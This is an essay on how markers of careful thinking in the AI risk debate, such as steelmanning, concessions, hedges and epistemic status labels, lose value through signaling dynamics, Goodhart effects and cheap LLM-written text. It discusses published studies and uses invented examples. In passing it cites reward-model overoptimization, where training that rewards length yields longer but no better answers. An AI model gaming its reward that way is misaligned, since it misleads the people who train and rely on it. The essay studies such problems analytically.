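If audiences reward a marker too highly, it stops distinguishing careful speakers from careless ones, because a reward of 15 justifies the 12 units of effort a careless speaker needs to display it. The same happens at the old reward if careless speakers find an easier way to imitate the marker. Difficulty alone doesn't make a marker informative. If everyone needs 12 units of effort to display it, nobody does so for a reward of 10 and everybody does for 15. A marker's usefulness depends on its *differential cost*, the extra effort a careless speaker needs, compared with a careful one, to display it. In the table, this is 8 at first and shrinks to 1 when the careless speaker's effort drops to 5.

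Spence counts time and psychological discomfort as signaling costs, so a concession has a higher cost for someone who hates admitting mistakes than for someone who doesn't mind. He also writes that a student "need not think of himself as signaling", and the same is true of a commentator who hedges out of habit.

Audiences could respond to easier imitation by asking for more steelmanning. Suppose the effort rises in proportion to the number of rounds, and the reward is still worth 10 units of effort. When a round took careless speakers 12 units, they gave up at five-sixths of a round, and a careful speaker could stand out with a little over 3.3 units. Once a round takes them 5 units, they keep going up to two rounds, and she needs more than 8. Each round still takes her 4 units, but she now has to give up most of the reward to show what she could once show for about a third of it.

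Employers in Spence's model also learn how productive workers are after hiring them, and they stop paying extra for education if educated workers disappoint them. But a reader who trusts a commentator on AI risk because he steelmans seldom finds out whether he was careful, so she can keep rewarding steelmanning after careless commentators have learned to copy it.

Real speakers come in more than two kinds. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ both in how they would act if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can game a test. As the stakes rise or gaming gets easier, people's behaviour reveals more about their skill at gaming and less about how they would act unjudged. On this account, a generous summary of the opposing view would become stronger evidence that its author can write such summaries well, and weaker evidence that the author would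 be generous if nobody were judging.

A marker can sometimes tell more once it is rewarded. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar students in Brazil who took the same standardised test, either as a low-stakes school assessment or as a high-stakes entrance exam for top universities. The gap in scores between richer and poorer students widened when the stakes were high, as one would expect if wealthy students were preparing for the test. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students did at college. Perhaps whatever makes people good at preparing for an exam also helps them at college.

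A marker can still be informative once it is rewarded, but much depends on what people do to earn the reward. A writer who wants applause for fairness and so reads six papers by people she disagrees with ends up knowing more about AI. A writer who keeps revising his draft to raise its score in a scoring tool probably doesn't.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that aiming at a measure can break its link with the goal. It builds on Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Most of its examples involve a regulator who wants one thing and measures another. In the AI risk debate, the audience is in the regulator's position because it wants careful thinking but measures it by the markers.

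In the mildest form, called *regressional*, a reader who follows whoever best predicted last year's AI news selects partly for skill and partly for luck. Manheim and Garrabrant model the measure as the goal plus random noise. If skill and luck vary equally, a forecaster who scored 20 points above average probably owes about 10 of them to skill, and her score will tend to fall by the other 10 next year. She is still the best choice, and nobody has cheated. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this is only the ordinary error of an imperfect measure, not what Goodhart's law is about. That seems fair for markers, because the scores included luck before anyone rewarded them.

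In the *extremal* form, the link between measure and goal holds over the usual range and fails outside it. Garrabrant's post uses the example of height and basketball. Tall people tend to play better, but the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Stated uncertainty can fail in the same way. A writer who gives a range for her P(doom) has probably thought harder than one who treats a single figure as obvious. But a writer who qualifies every sentence until no evidence could count against her isn't necessarily the most careful, and if readers reward each extra hedge, writers will end up writing like that.

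*Causal* failures come from acting on the measure directly. Careful people make concessions because they look for evidence against their views and sometimes find it. If an editor notices this and asks every contributor for one concession per article, she will get them even from contributors who haven't looked for such evidence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) offers a hypothetical parallel from the training of language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a training process that comes to reward length will produce longer answers that are no better. Garrabrant points out that this problem goes away when people only observe a measure. A reader who privately notes who makes concessions therefore doesn't weaken the marker the way the editor does.

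The *adversarial* form requires somebody whose goals differ from the audience's. For example, a lobbyist for an AI company, or for a ban on advanced AI, might know that legislators trust people who steelman. He opens with a generous account of his opponents' second-best argument and never mentions their best one. This is the only one of the four examples that involves an intention to deceive.

Even adversarial failures don't always require someone who means to do harm. Manheim and Garrabrant count the "cobra effect" as an adversarial failure. It is named after a story in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The breeders wanted income, and the harm to the policy was a by-product. Similarly, a columnist who finds that fair-minded openings bring in subscribers may write more of them and still believe what she writes.

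When adversaries are no more capable than humans, Garrabrant suggests keeping the measure secret, as an employer might by not telling staff how she evaluates them. It is too late to keep many markers of good judgement secret. For example, researchers have published instructions for sounding receptive.

### Honest advisers who shade the truth

In the cases so far, markers lost value because people copied them. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows how an honest and well-informed adviser can also mislead people, even if she only wants them to make good decisions. The model concerns cheap talk, meaning statements that take no money or effort to make, so Spence's condition can't keep anyone honest. The adviser's reputation also matters, because she will give advice again later.

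In his example, a social scientist who isn't racist has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to fight racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is mistaken, just so that he will listen to her next time.

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose an official asks a researcher whether a new AI model is dangerous. He initially thinks danger and safety are equally likely. He also thinks there is a 50% chance that she is an alarmist, who would report danger whatever the evidence, and a 50% chance that she will honestly report what she finds. Honest researchers' findings are right 80% of the time. With these invented numbers, Morris's formula implies that a report of danger should raise his estimate of danger from 50% to only 60%. If he had been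 90% sure of her honesty, it would have risen to about 75%. So she has good reason to protect her reputation, even if she cares only about his decisions.

Reporting danger hurts that reputation because every alarmist does it too. If the model turns out to be safe, his confidence in her honesty drops from 50% to 17%. More surprisingly, it drops to 44% even if the model proves dangerous, as she said, because an alarmist was more likely than an honest person to report danger. A report of safety would have convinced him that she was honest, since no alarmist would have given one.

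The honest adviser is therefore tempted to play down what she found so that she has more influence later. Alarmists can reason the same way and start sounding moderate. Morris proves that when talk takes no effort and the honest adviser cares enough about her reputation, her advice carries no information at all. In Spence's model, by contrast, a stronger wish to stand out from the other group would tend to help people do so.

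The argument holds whichever bias the official fears. If he suspects that researchers are protecting the AI industry, an honest researcher who finds a model safe has reason to sound worried. A commentator might hedge her fears in front of economists and her reassurances in front of safety researchers, and neither audience could tell how much of the hedging was real doubt.

Reputation still does some good. Morris identifies a discipline effect, in which biased advisers slant their advice less because they want to be trusted, and a sorting effect, in which listeners learn who is biased. The loss of honest advice works against both, and any of the three can dominate. His result is a theorem about idealised advisers, so we can't use it to estimate how often AI researchers adjust their stated opinions.

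Uninformed speakers can do similar damage. In the *Bayesian Bullshit* (2024) model, the mere possibility that a speaker knows nothing changes how informed speakers talk. If uninformed speakers would always push for more of something, both the listener and the informed speaker end up worse off. Confident amateurs could therefore make expert commentary on AI less informative even if they never persuaded anyone.

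### Have language models made imitation cheaper?

Language models could be the sort of invention that cuts a careless speaker's effort from 12 to 5. Anyone can ask one for the best case against their own view, a paragraph of plausible doubts, or a polite reply to an insult. We know less about how far this has weakened the markers in the AI risk debate, because the best measurements come from job applications.

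In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace where workers bid for jobs and attach short written proposals. They had a language model score about 1.6 million of the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well each was tailored to the job. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored proposals. Workers who put in more effort were also more likely to do the job well if hired. Tailoring therefore worked much as education does in Spence's model, and employers were willing to pay for it.

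The table compares that period with the spring and summer of 2024. The amount employers would pay is an estimate based on whom they hired.

| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Median time spent on an application | 42 seconds | 26 seconds |
| What employers would pay for a proposal one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |

The last row understates the change because scores also became more spread out, so one standard deviation covered more points. Per point on the scale, the estimates work out to about $9 before ChatGPT and $3 afterwards. Scores also stopped predicting whether the hired worker would complete the job successfully. Among proposals from the site's own AI writing tool, the link between effort and quality reversed, and workers who spent longer had lower scores. Perhaps editing the tool's drafts made them less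 tailored, though Galdin and Silbert's figures can't confirm that.

These measurements show a marker losing value, but other things also changed between the two periods they compare. The average number of applications per job, for instance, rose from 29 to 63. Galdin and Silbert also couldn't see who was using ChatGPT outside the site.

The study's most dramatic figures come from a simulation, not from observed hiring. The simulation used a model of the market before ChatGPT and assumed that written proposals carried no information. In it, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

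Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, reports similar findings from two other studies of job applications. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that written applications became less informative and that employers turned to work histories instead. Abbas Nejad and colleagues (2026) found that AI improved the cover letters of weaker applicants most, as we would expect if the gap in effort between weaker and stronger applicants were shrinking. But writing help need not mislead employers. Vaccari also mentions an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which an older, non-generative writing tool led to more hiring, with no evidence that employers were less satisfied. Clumsy prose can hide ability, so removing it may make some applicants easier to judge.

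In his own contribution, a theoretical model, Vaccari assumes that AI saves everyone effort but saves less able people more. Able people must then produce more to stand out, as in the steelmanning example above, and the extra work can take more effort than AI saves. In some outcomes of the model, everyone submits the same thing, with the less able using AI and the more able working by hand. People can still prove their ability through evidence that AI can't easily produce for them, such as a supervised work trial.

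The closest measurement for courtesy is in *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (2026), which examines replies to attacks on a speaker's character. Human debaters attacked their opponent's character in return 32% of the time and gave a logical rebuttal 59% of the time. Most of the language models tested seldom attacked in return, with the exception of more advanced models such as Gemini 3 Pro. The study links this restraint to training that steers models away from harmful output. A commentator who lets a model draft her replies can therefore often look patient without controlling her temper. This is an inference from the models' behaviour, since the study did not examine how audiences judged the replies.

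The claim that language models have made steelmanning and hedging useless as markers of good judgement is even more speculative. Harris suggests that fake experts might use the models to generate credible-looking arguments, but he offers no measurements. A direct test would need to identify which commentators had thought carefully without relying on their prose, then compare how often careful and less careful commentators steelmanned or hedged before and after the models arrived.

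The effect could be smaller than in job applications, or it could be worse. A commentator who posts a steelman written by a model may have to defend it when somebody asks a follow-up question, whereas a freelancer's proposal only has to hold up to a quick read. Some writers will also learn from what the model gives them. A person who asks for the best objection to her view of AI and finds that she can't answer it may change her mind. Easily generated steelmen can therefore improve a writer's thinking, even though they make steelmanning a less reliable sign that a writer has thought about the issue.

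Employers on Freelancer.com could see whether the work got done, and they now pay much less for a well-tailored proposal. Readers of AI commentary have no such check, so they could go on trusting people for their steelmen and hedges long after these have stopped being evidence of good judgement.

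## How can steelmanning and concessions be empty?

Readers can still compare a steelman with what the writer's opponents actually argue. They can also check whether a concession changed anything else in the writer's text.

### Steelmanning, charity and the Ideological Turing test

Suppose a man writes to a newspaper that AI will kill us because it will resent being our slave. A columnist who thinks the danger is small could steelman him by answering the argument from instrumental convergence instead. She could be charitable and assume he was trying to make that argument. Or she could pass an *Ideological Turing test* by explaining his own reasoning about resentment so well that people who share it would take her for one of them. The test is named after the mathematician Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a human's.

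Commentators on AI risk have argued for years about which of these to practise. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls steelmanning "a useful niche skill" that doesn't belong in most arguments. He points out that what somebody believes is a question of fact, and that people who replace the belief with a better one get the fact wrong. The letter writer expects resentment. If the columnist responds to instrumental convergence instead, nobody has examined the letter writer's belief, and he has no chance to find out what is wrong with it.

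Bensinger likes charity even less, because the word conflates being friendly to people with being accurate about them. The columnist can be friendly and still report that the man's argument is bad. Bensinger would rather people tried to pass each other's Ideological Turing Tests, by which he means describing someone's beliefs and reasoning correctly, not copying their jargon. He would reserve steelmanning for brainstorming.

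He also quotes two people whose views others often try to improve. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that steelmen of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Yudkowsky wrote that steelmanning usually ends up as "weakmanning by comparison", meaning that the supposedly improved argument is weaker than the one the person who holds the view would have given.

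A steelman can be empty even when the writer is honest. It is the best case she can think of for a view she rejects. If she has thought about the subject for long, she has probably already weighed that case and found it unconvincing. An argument that would change her mind is more likely to be one that hasn't occurred to her, so she can't include it. She may therefore offer what is really a strawman and sincerely believe she has been generous.

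Zack Davis replied that Bensinger has his priorities backwards. Davis mostly wants to know about the world, and he is interested in other people's beliefs as a way of learning about it. If someone criticises his idea badly, but a repaired version of the criticism would expose a real flaw, he loses out by answering only the bad version. Programmers routinely make such repairs when they fix a colleague's suggested change before using it. Davis also doesn't want critics to have to prove that they can pass for him before they point out his mistakes, because he would then hear about fewer of them. He couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception, and he thinks that is basically fine. He grants that some people make an argument worse while believing they are improving it, and he would ask them to restate the original first.

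Davis seems right about how to investigate AI risk. A reader who wants to know how dangerous AI is should want the best arguments, whether or not LeCun or Yudkowsky ever used them. But people who treat steelmanning as a marker of good judgement are trying to judge the commentator. Bensinger's standard is better for that, because an argument her opponents never made can't show that she understood them. A writer can meet both standards by first reporting her opponents' arguments in terms they would accept, then offering a stronger version that she labels as her own. Readers can check the report even if they can't judge the stronger version.

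### Hollow steelmen

The easiest way to write an empty steelman is to choose an argument one can already answer. A writer who expects catastrophe might say the best case for calm is that machines can't really think, and then list what AI models can do. This avoids a harder argument, that developers release AI systems gradually and can fix faults as they appear. A sceptic might present a rising graph as the best reason to worry, and then point out that trends end. He can also replace his opponents' values with his own. If campaigners want to pause AI development to prevent extinction, he can say the best case for a pause is that it would protect jobs, and then argue that it would lead to job losses, without mentioning extinction.

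Other steelmen leave out a premise that the argument needs. The usual argument for catastrophe depends on the claim that people could not correct a powerful AI system once it had started to misbehave. If a steelman omits that claim, worried researchers seem to have forgotten that AI systems can be switched off. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that AI is a "normal technology", and much of their case depends on how slowly people adopt inventions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan answers the question of how soon AI's transformative effects will unfold with "Over decades." A summary that left this out would make him seem to deny that AI is powerful.

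Every sentence in such a summary can be accurate, so checking quotations won't expose the problem. Asking whether the conclusion follows from the stated premises helps more. If a summary makes intelligent people look as if they have missed something obvious, it probably omits their answer.

Some writers state the opposing view well, praise it as serious and thoughtful, and then ignore it. For example, a steelman of the view that AI systems will stay controllable is empty if a reader could delete it without having to change the rest of the essay. A writer who takes the argument seriously answers it, limits her own claim because of it, or explains why she holds her view despite having no answer.

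A steelman can also be empty if it is written for allies who can't tell whether it is accurate. Readers of a newsletter sceptical of AI risk may praise its account of AI safety research as fair when none of them has read any of that research, and readers worried about AI risk may be just as easily impressed by an account of the sceptics' views. Their praise shows only that the summary sounded generous to people who already disagreed with the view. To find out whether it is fair, someone has to ask people who hold that view.

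### Letting opponents judge

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a critic should restate her target's position so well that the target replies, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." A polite target might say this even if the restatement is poor, so an Ideological Turing Test hides who is speaking.

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test on Econlib (2011), after the economist Paul Krugman said that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives couldn't explain liberal ones. Caplan offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on which one wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. Random guessing would identify the impostor one time in six, so an impostor has done very well if only about a sixth of the voters catch him.

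In a version for AI risk, a sceptic would join five researchers who expect catastrophe and answer questions from others who expect it. Someone who expects catastrophe would then do the same among sceptics. Caplan adds that a fair comparison needs people from the same field. A philosopher who fails to pass for a machine-learning engineer may lack only the engineer's vocabulary.

An empty steelman should do badly with judges who hold the view that the impostor is pretending to hold. They know what they believe, so they are likely to notice a swapped argument or a missing premise, and they can ask about it. Praising the view wouldn't help the impostor either, since people rarely describe their own opinion as a thoughtful position that deserves respect.

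Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, ran a simpler version on a large scale. They recruited 600 people in Britain, 100 from each side of disputes over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated how far they agreed with these reasons, without knowing who had written them. A reason passed the absolute test if people who really held the view agreed or strongly agreed with it. It passed the relative test if they agreed with it at least as much as with an average reason from their own side. The table shows how often people's imitations of the other side passed each test.

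| Writers | Passed the absolute test | Passed the relative test |
|---|---|---|
| Vegans | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | 71% | 71% |
| Against Covid-19 vaccination | 54% | 54% |
| For Covid-19 vaccination | 49% | 54% |
| Leave voters | 46% | 64% |
| Remain voters | 44% | 66% |

Vegans look much worse than non-vegans on the absolute test because non-vegans are lukewarm about all reasons for not being vegan, including those given by other non-vegans. A similar test on AI risk would need to compare imitators' reasons with those given by real members of the group. Otherwise, people imitating a group that seldom agrees strongly with anything would look ignorant.

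People who passed the test were less likely to think their opponents ignorant or immoral, as you would expect if it measures open-mindedness, but the differences were often tiny. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. People who said they read more about the topic, or discussed it more with opponents, were no more likely to pass.

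Brand and colleagues also put the answers into the first person and removed insults before anyone rated them, so a line about "idiots" who expect a vaccine to make them magnetic became "I think I will become magnetic". This made sense for measuring whether people knew the other side's reasons, but it means someone could pass while despising everyone who held the view.

### What a fluent imitator can get away with

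Short written tests may be too easy to pass. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a study in which 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words explaining why they were Democrats or Republicans. About half were lying, and they could earn a bonus by convincing most readers. Another 746 people, who were paid for correct answers, tried to tell the real statements from the fakes. They did no better than chance, even when judging statements from their own party. A statistical model sorted the statements correctly about 70% of the time, so the fakes did differ from the real ones in ways that readers missed.

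If nearly anyone can pass such a test, passing is weak evidence of careful thought. A hundred words on AI risk might be a harder test, because Americans constantly hear both political parties' arguments, whereas most of the AI experts in Field's survey didn't know instrumental convergence well. Difficulty also seems to vary between political topics. According to Experimental History, an earlier study by Mike Yeomans found that people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare.

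Longer answers and live questions might make the test harder, but the economist Noah Smith doubts that even an hour's questioning would reveal understanding. In *Against Ideological Turing Test* (Noahpinion, 2014), he argues that an ideology has a limited stock of questions and answers, which an impostor can memorise. He gives a fluent defence of an axiom of Austrian economics, copied from an Austrian website, then admits he has no idea what it means. He also cites Alan Sokal, a physicist who got a nonsensical article into a cultural-studies journal. But some of Smith's readers replied that the editors said they had published it because a physicist wrote it, in which case Sokal hadn't passed for a cultural-studies scholar.

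Smith's objection is strong against questions that have stock answers. A judge who asks why an AI system would resist being switched off will hear about instrumental convergence from anyone who has prepared. She would learn more by asking which parts of the argument would still hold if developers could read an AI system's goals directly. To answer that, a person has to understand how each premise supports the conclusion. People can prepare for some questions of this kind too, but AI changes quickly enough for judges to keep thinking of new ones.

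Language models make the written test easier still. In *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (2025), people rated political comments from a specially trained model as more credible than comments written by humans. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models and found that their stance on political issues shifted by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale when the question was built on one side's assumptions instead of the other's. A model can therefore argue fluently for a view without holding any settled view itself, and so can a person who pastes in its answers. The test would have to take place live, where contestants can't consult a model.

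Someone who understands a view can also fail an ideological Turing test. In Bet On It's *How to Make Me Lose an Ideological Turing Test*, Caplan predicts that questions about the news would expose him, because he doesn't follow it, and that he would be bad at imitating political moods. An AI sceptic might know every argument for catastrophe and still give herself away by missing a joke that everyone in the field knows. Bensinger's version avoids this problem by asking only for the beliefs and the reasoning, but judges then have to ignore the cues that people use to recognise those who share their views.

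Attempting the test can be useful even without judges. Before debating the economist Robin Hanson, who doubts that AI will cause catastrophe, Liron Shapira rehearsed Hanson's side at length. He reports in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* that this "wasn't quite enough to fully anticipate the real Robin's answers". This supports Bensinger's argument, because a steelman written in private would have had the same gaps and nobody would have noticed them.

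Even a deserved pass shows only that a person knows the opposing case. A good lobbyist could pass easily, because knowing what her opponents think is part of her job. Her concessions are a better guide to whether she has let their arguments affect her own view.

### Does the concession change anything?

A concession is token if the speaker admits a point but keeps the same conclusion, confidence and recommendations. A real change in any one of the three is enough to make it more than token. Answering an objection doesn't count as conceding it, although audiences often find speakers more credible when they answer objections.

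Here is an invented passage by someone who expects catastrophe:

> Sceptics are right that I can't show a rogue AI would defeat all the other AI systems that people could use against it. That is a serious objection, and my side should talk about it more. But advanced AI will almost certainly kill us all, and governments must halt its development now.

Without its first two sentences, the passage would make the same claim with the same certainty and the same demand. In this version the concession has consequences:

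> Sceptics are right that I can't show a rogue AI would defeat all the other AI systems that people could use against it. My case depended on that, so I now think catastrophe is about as likely as not, rather than almost certain. I would still slow development, but I don't want governments to halt it completely, because we may need some of those systems for defence.

An invented sceptic can make the same mistake:

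> It is true that AI companies can't yet make their models follow instructions reliably, and I respect the researchers who keep reminding us of it. But the idea that AI could wipe us out is a fantasy, and new safety laws would only hold back a useful technology.

He could write this instead:

> AI companies can't yet make their models follow instructions reliably. I used to call the idea that AI could wipe us out a fantasy, but I can't say that about systems whose makers don't fully control them. I still think it very unlikely, perhaps 1%. Most new safety laws would do more harm than good, but I would support one that keeps AI models away from weapons and power grids until their makers can show that the models follow instructions.

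Neither writer has changed sides. The first is still very worried, and the sceptic still opposes most regulation. The sceptic's estimate has moved by only one percentage point, but he no longer claims that catastrophe is impossible, and he now supports a law he would have rejected before.

The test can be unfair to someone who took the point into account long ago. If the first writer had always assumed that friendly AI systems might help, and had lowered her estimate accordingly, she would have nothing left to change. She can say so, and give the estimate she would have without that possibility. A trivial admission shouldn't change anything either. A sceptic who got the date of a paper wrong can correct it and carry on, but he shouldn't expect much credit for open-mindedness.

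People can also fake a change of mind. A writer who has always put the risk at 20% can say that a critic brought her down from 40%, and she will seem responsive to criticism. Readers can sometimes check this against her earlier writing, but not if she never gave a figure.

### Passages from both sides

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. On the book's website, *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* responds to the many AI scientists who reject this. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that expert disagreement "doesn't establish the book's thesis", and conclude only that it is a sign of an immature field and gives no grounds for reassurance. The concession has substance in this argument because it limits what they claim, but it doesn't lower their confidence in the book's thesis, which they base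 on other arguments.

They also raise a good objection to their own reasoning. They grant that immaturity is a sign of safety in most fields, because physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building a bomb. Their answer is that AI companies "grow" systems without understanding how they work, so a lack of understanding doesn't stop the companies from building powerful ones. The three-part test doesn't apply because this is a rebuttal, but it addresses a real difficulty and the answer is reasonable.

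Their account of the other side fails. They name LeCun and Andrew Ng, another well-known AI researcher, as dissenters but don't give either man's reasons. They then imagine physicists who grow nuclear bombs without understanding them. Two-thirds of the most decorated physicists warn of deadly radiation, and the rest reply, "That sounds ridiculous!" and complain that somebody is always predicting doom. LeCun's admirers would hardly accept this as his position, and a reader couldn't use it to pass as one of them. The two-thirds figure seems to come from three Turing Award winners, two of whom are worried. Field's larger survey, though unrepresentative, found opinion more evenly divided.

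Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers to compare both sides' arguments for themselves, and a short answer to one question can't cover the whole debate. But they also say that some eminent scientists dismiss the danger "without articulating much in the way of counterargument", so they should have given readers at least one counterargument in the dissenters' own terms.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, is a similarly prominent sceptical text. They write, "Of course, we cannot be certain of our predictions." That would be a token concession on its own, but they add that they are describing the median outcome, the one in the middle of the range they consider possible. They also recommend that policymakers make reducing uncertainty a major goal and rely on resilience, society's capacity to absorb shocks and recover, to deal with catastrophic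 risks. People who felt sure of their forecast would have less reason to recommend either, so the admission affects both the conclusion and the recommendations.

Narayanan and Kapoor's concession doesn't fully address their opponents' main worry. Extinction could be too unlikely to change the median outcome but still likely enough to justify drastic measures. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. To weigh that risk, a reader also needs to know how likely it is that AI won't be one, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they haven't tried to quantify probabilities.

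*AI as Normal Technology* says in a note to readers that it states a worldview and does not try to answer possible counterarguments point by point. Stephens quotes the note in a post with the same title. The paper doesn't claim to have steelmanned anyone, and this is better than a hollow steelman because the note warns readers not to assume that the opposing case has been dealt with.

Their later guide to the essay, on the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, contains one concession of each kind. They admit that they should have made it clearer that resilience also matters for "more diffuse risks", which slightly extends their recommendation. They also grant that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, since "normal" may have misled some readers, but they keep the old one because it signals their opposition to treating AI as exceptional. By the three-part test, the second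 concession is token but harmless, since they explain why they aren't acting on it.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the essay from Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, sets out six of the sceptics' theses and argues against them. One is that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Narayanan and Kapoor had called it "incoherent as usually conceptualized", which leaves room for some better-defined version, so they might well object to the paraphrase. But the reply also directs readers to three debates between members of the group and Narayanan or Kapoor, where readers can hear the two men state their own views.

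Some concessions in less formal writing are emptier. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the blogger oliviahelens, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" if the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. The blogger then says the real question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any other technology has. The concession narrows the dispute, and readers can hold the blogger to it if a later post predicts mass unemployment by 2035. But it doesn't affect the conclusion, because the new question is only about what might happen, and a "yes" is easy to defend.

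Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, describes a tweet by Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, as absurd. He concedes that it is "perhaps not representative of all doomers" but takes back most of the concession by adding that it is "certainly typical" of what he has heard from many. He then quotes with approval another writer's claim that the doomer community's predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception", a judgement on the whole group. He is more careful in his title, where he criticises only those who think human-level AI is close.

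Sceptics who want to answer a whole movement must also decide whose version of its argument to use. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say that the AI safety community has no standard argument or text, so they respond to Yudkowsky and Soares's book because Yudkowsky is the community's central figure. They published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, and have a stake in the matter because, they say, critics expect the company's work to destroy the world. Responding to a book has an advantage over writing their own steelman, because anyone can check their account against the text. But many people who worry about AI, including Christiano, think catastrophe is much less likely than Yudkowsky does. Even a complete refutation of the book might not answer someone who wants stricter testing because they think the chance is 10%.

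## How can stated uncertainty and predictions avoid being tested?

In the title of their essay, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu accuse people who expect catastrophe of telling unfalsifiable stories, which no event could show to be wrong. Sceptics and people who sound modest can also make claims that can't be tested. A writer who says "I might be wrong" admits something true of everyone, and readers can't hold her to it.

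Compare that with an invented sceptic who commits himself:

> I think there is a 70% chance that companies will keep control of their AI systems as the systems improve. My main doubt is whether they would notice if they were losing it. If a company found that its AI had been working against it for a year, I would drop to 50%.

He says what he is unsure about, how unsure he is and what discovery would change his mind. A reader who knows nothing about AI can wait for such a discovery and see whether he changes his mind.

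Hedges are less useful when a writer attaches one to every claim. If she uses "I think" and "probably" both when predicting growth in chip sales and when predicting the end of civilisation, readers can't tell which claim she would defend and which she would drop. If readers could cross out every hedge and still rank her claims in the same order of confidence, the hedges gave no information about how the claims differ.

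Other writers hedge only where a firm claim could embarrass them. One who expects catastrophe might write that humans will certainly lose control of the future to AI, but that next year's models may or may not be much better. A sceptic might write that language models will never truly understand anything, though they could improve at some tasks. Both hedge the claims that will soon be tested while stating firmly the ones nobody can check. Claims about the distant future usually deserve more doubt than claims about next year, so the opposite pattern is a bad sign, whatever the writer's reason for it.

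### Epistemic status labels

Writers on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, often open a post with an "epistemic status", a short note on how far to trust it. Some notes are very specific. One writer on information-security consulting disclosed having spent one year in a junior role and seen five projects, and another admitted to highly motivated reasoning in favour of veganism. Other writers say only that they are uncertain and would welcome feedback, which they could say about almost any post.

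Defenders of the labels say the labels reveal biases and effort that readers couldn't otherwise see, and make it easier for commenters to disagree. They also hope the labels will stop beliefs from spreading through people deferring to one another. If Bob and Carol believe something only because Ann does, they are like Goldman's disciples, yet Ann may grow more confident when she hears that they agree. This wouldn't happen if each person noted where the belief came from. The defenders admit that readers sometimes accept a post's conclusions despite the label, and that a writer can come to think a line at the top is enough. They advise writers to repeat the doubt beside the claim it applies to.

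Chi, an EA Forum user who was trying to use fewer qualifiers, thinks the community means to reward people for saying how sure they are, but also gives some of that reward to "anxious social signalling", which looks similar. When a book asked Chi to guess whether a man or a woman had spoken a line that apologised repeatedly for making a suggestion, Chi immediately thought the speaker must be an effective altruist. People also hedge to keep a conversation friendly, to avoid looking silly if they turn out to be wrong, or because they doubt that their comment deserves anyone's time. Chi thinks an outsider often can't tell these apart without knowing the speaker's intention, and describes having to work out the intention behind one of Chi's own uses of "I could be wrong".

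Chi's evidence is personal experience, and some people who replied had experienced something different. One said that admitting uncertainty made him more relaxed, and that a person can be unsure without being anxious. He suggested encouraging habits that are harder to copy, such as putting numbers on beliefs and saying when an argument has changed one's mind. Chi liked the idea but feared it would scare off people who already find it hard to post. Another user objected that numbers are also unsatisfactory unless they come with a track record or some reasoning.

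Elsewhere on the forum, a user describes an arms race in humble writing, in which plainly stated ideas look worse beside everyone else's modest ones. The invented figures for steelmanning followed the same pattern. In such an arms race, a specific label remains informative better than a general one does. Anyone can write "very uncertain", but "I have seen five projects" is a factual claim that somebody may know is false.

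### Words that fit any outcome

Predictions can escape testing in a similar way. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has scored experts' forecasts for decades, complains that many public forecasts cannot be scored because they use words such as "could" and "might" and give no date. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and the journalist Dan Gardner discuss a 2010 open letter in which economists and commentators warned that the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases risked causing inflation. Inflation stayed low for years. When Bloomberg asked the signatories about this in 2014, the historian Niall Ferguson pointed out that they had written "risk" and given no date.

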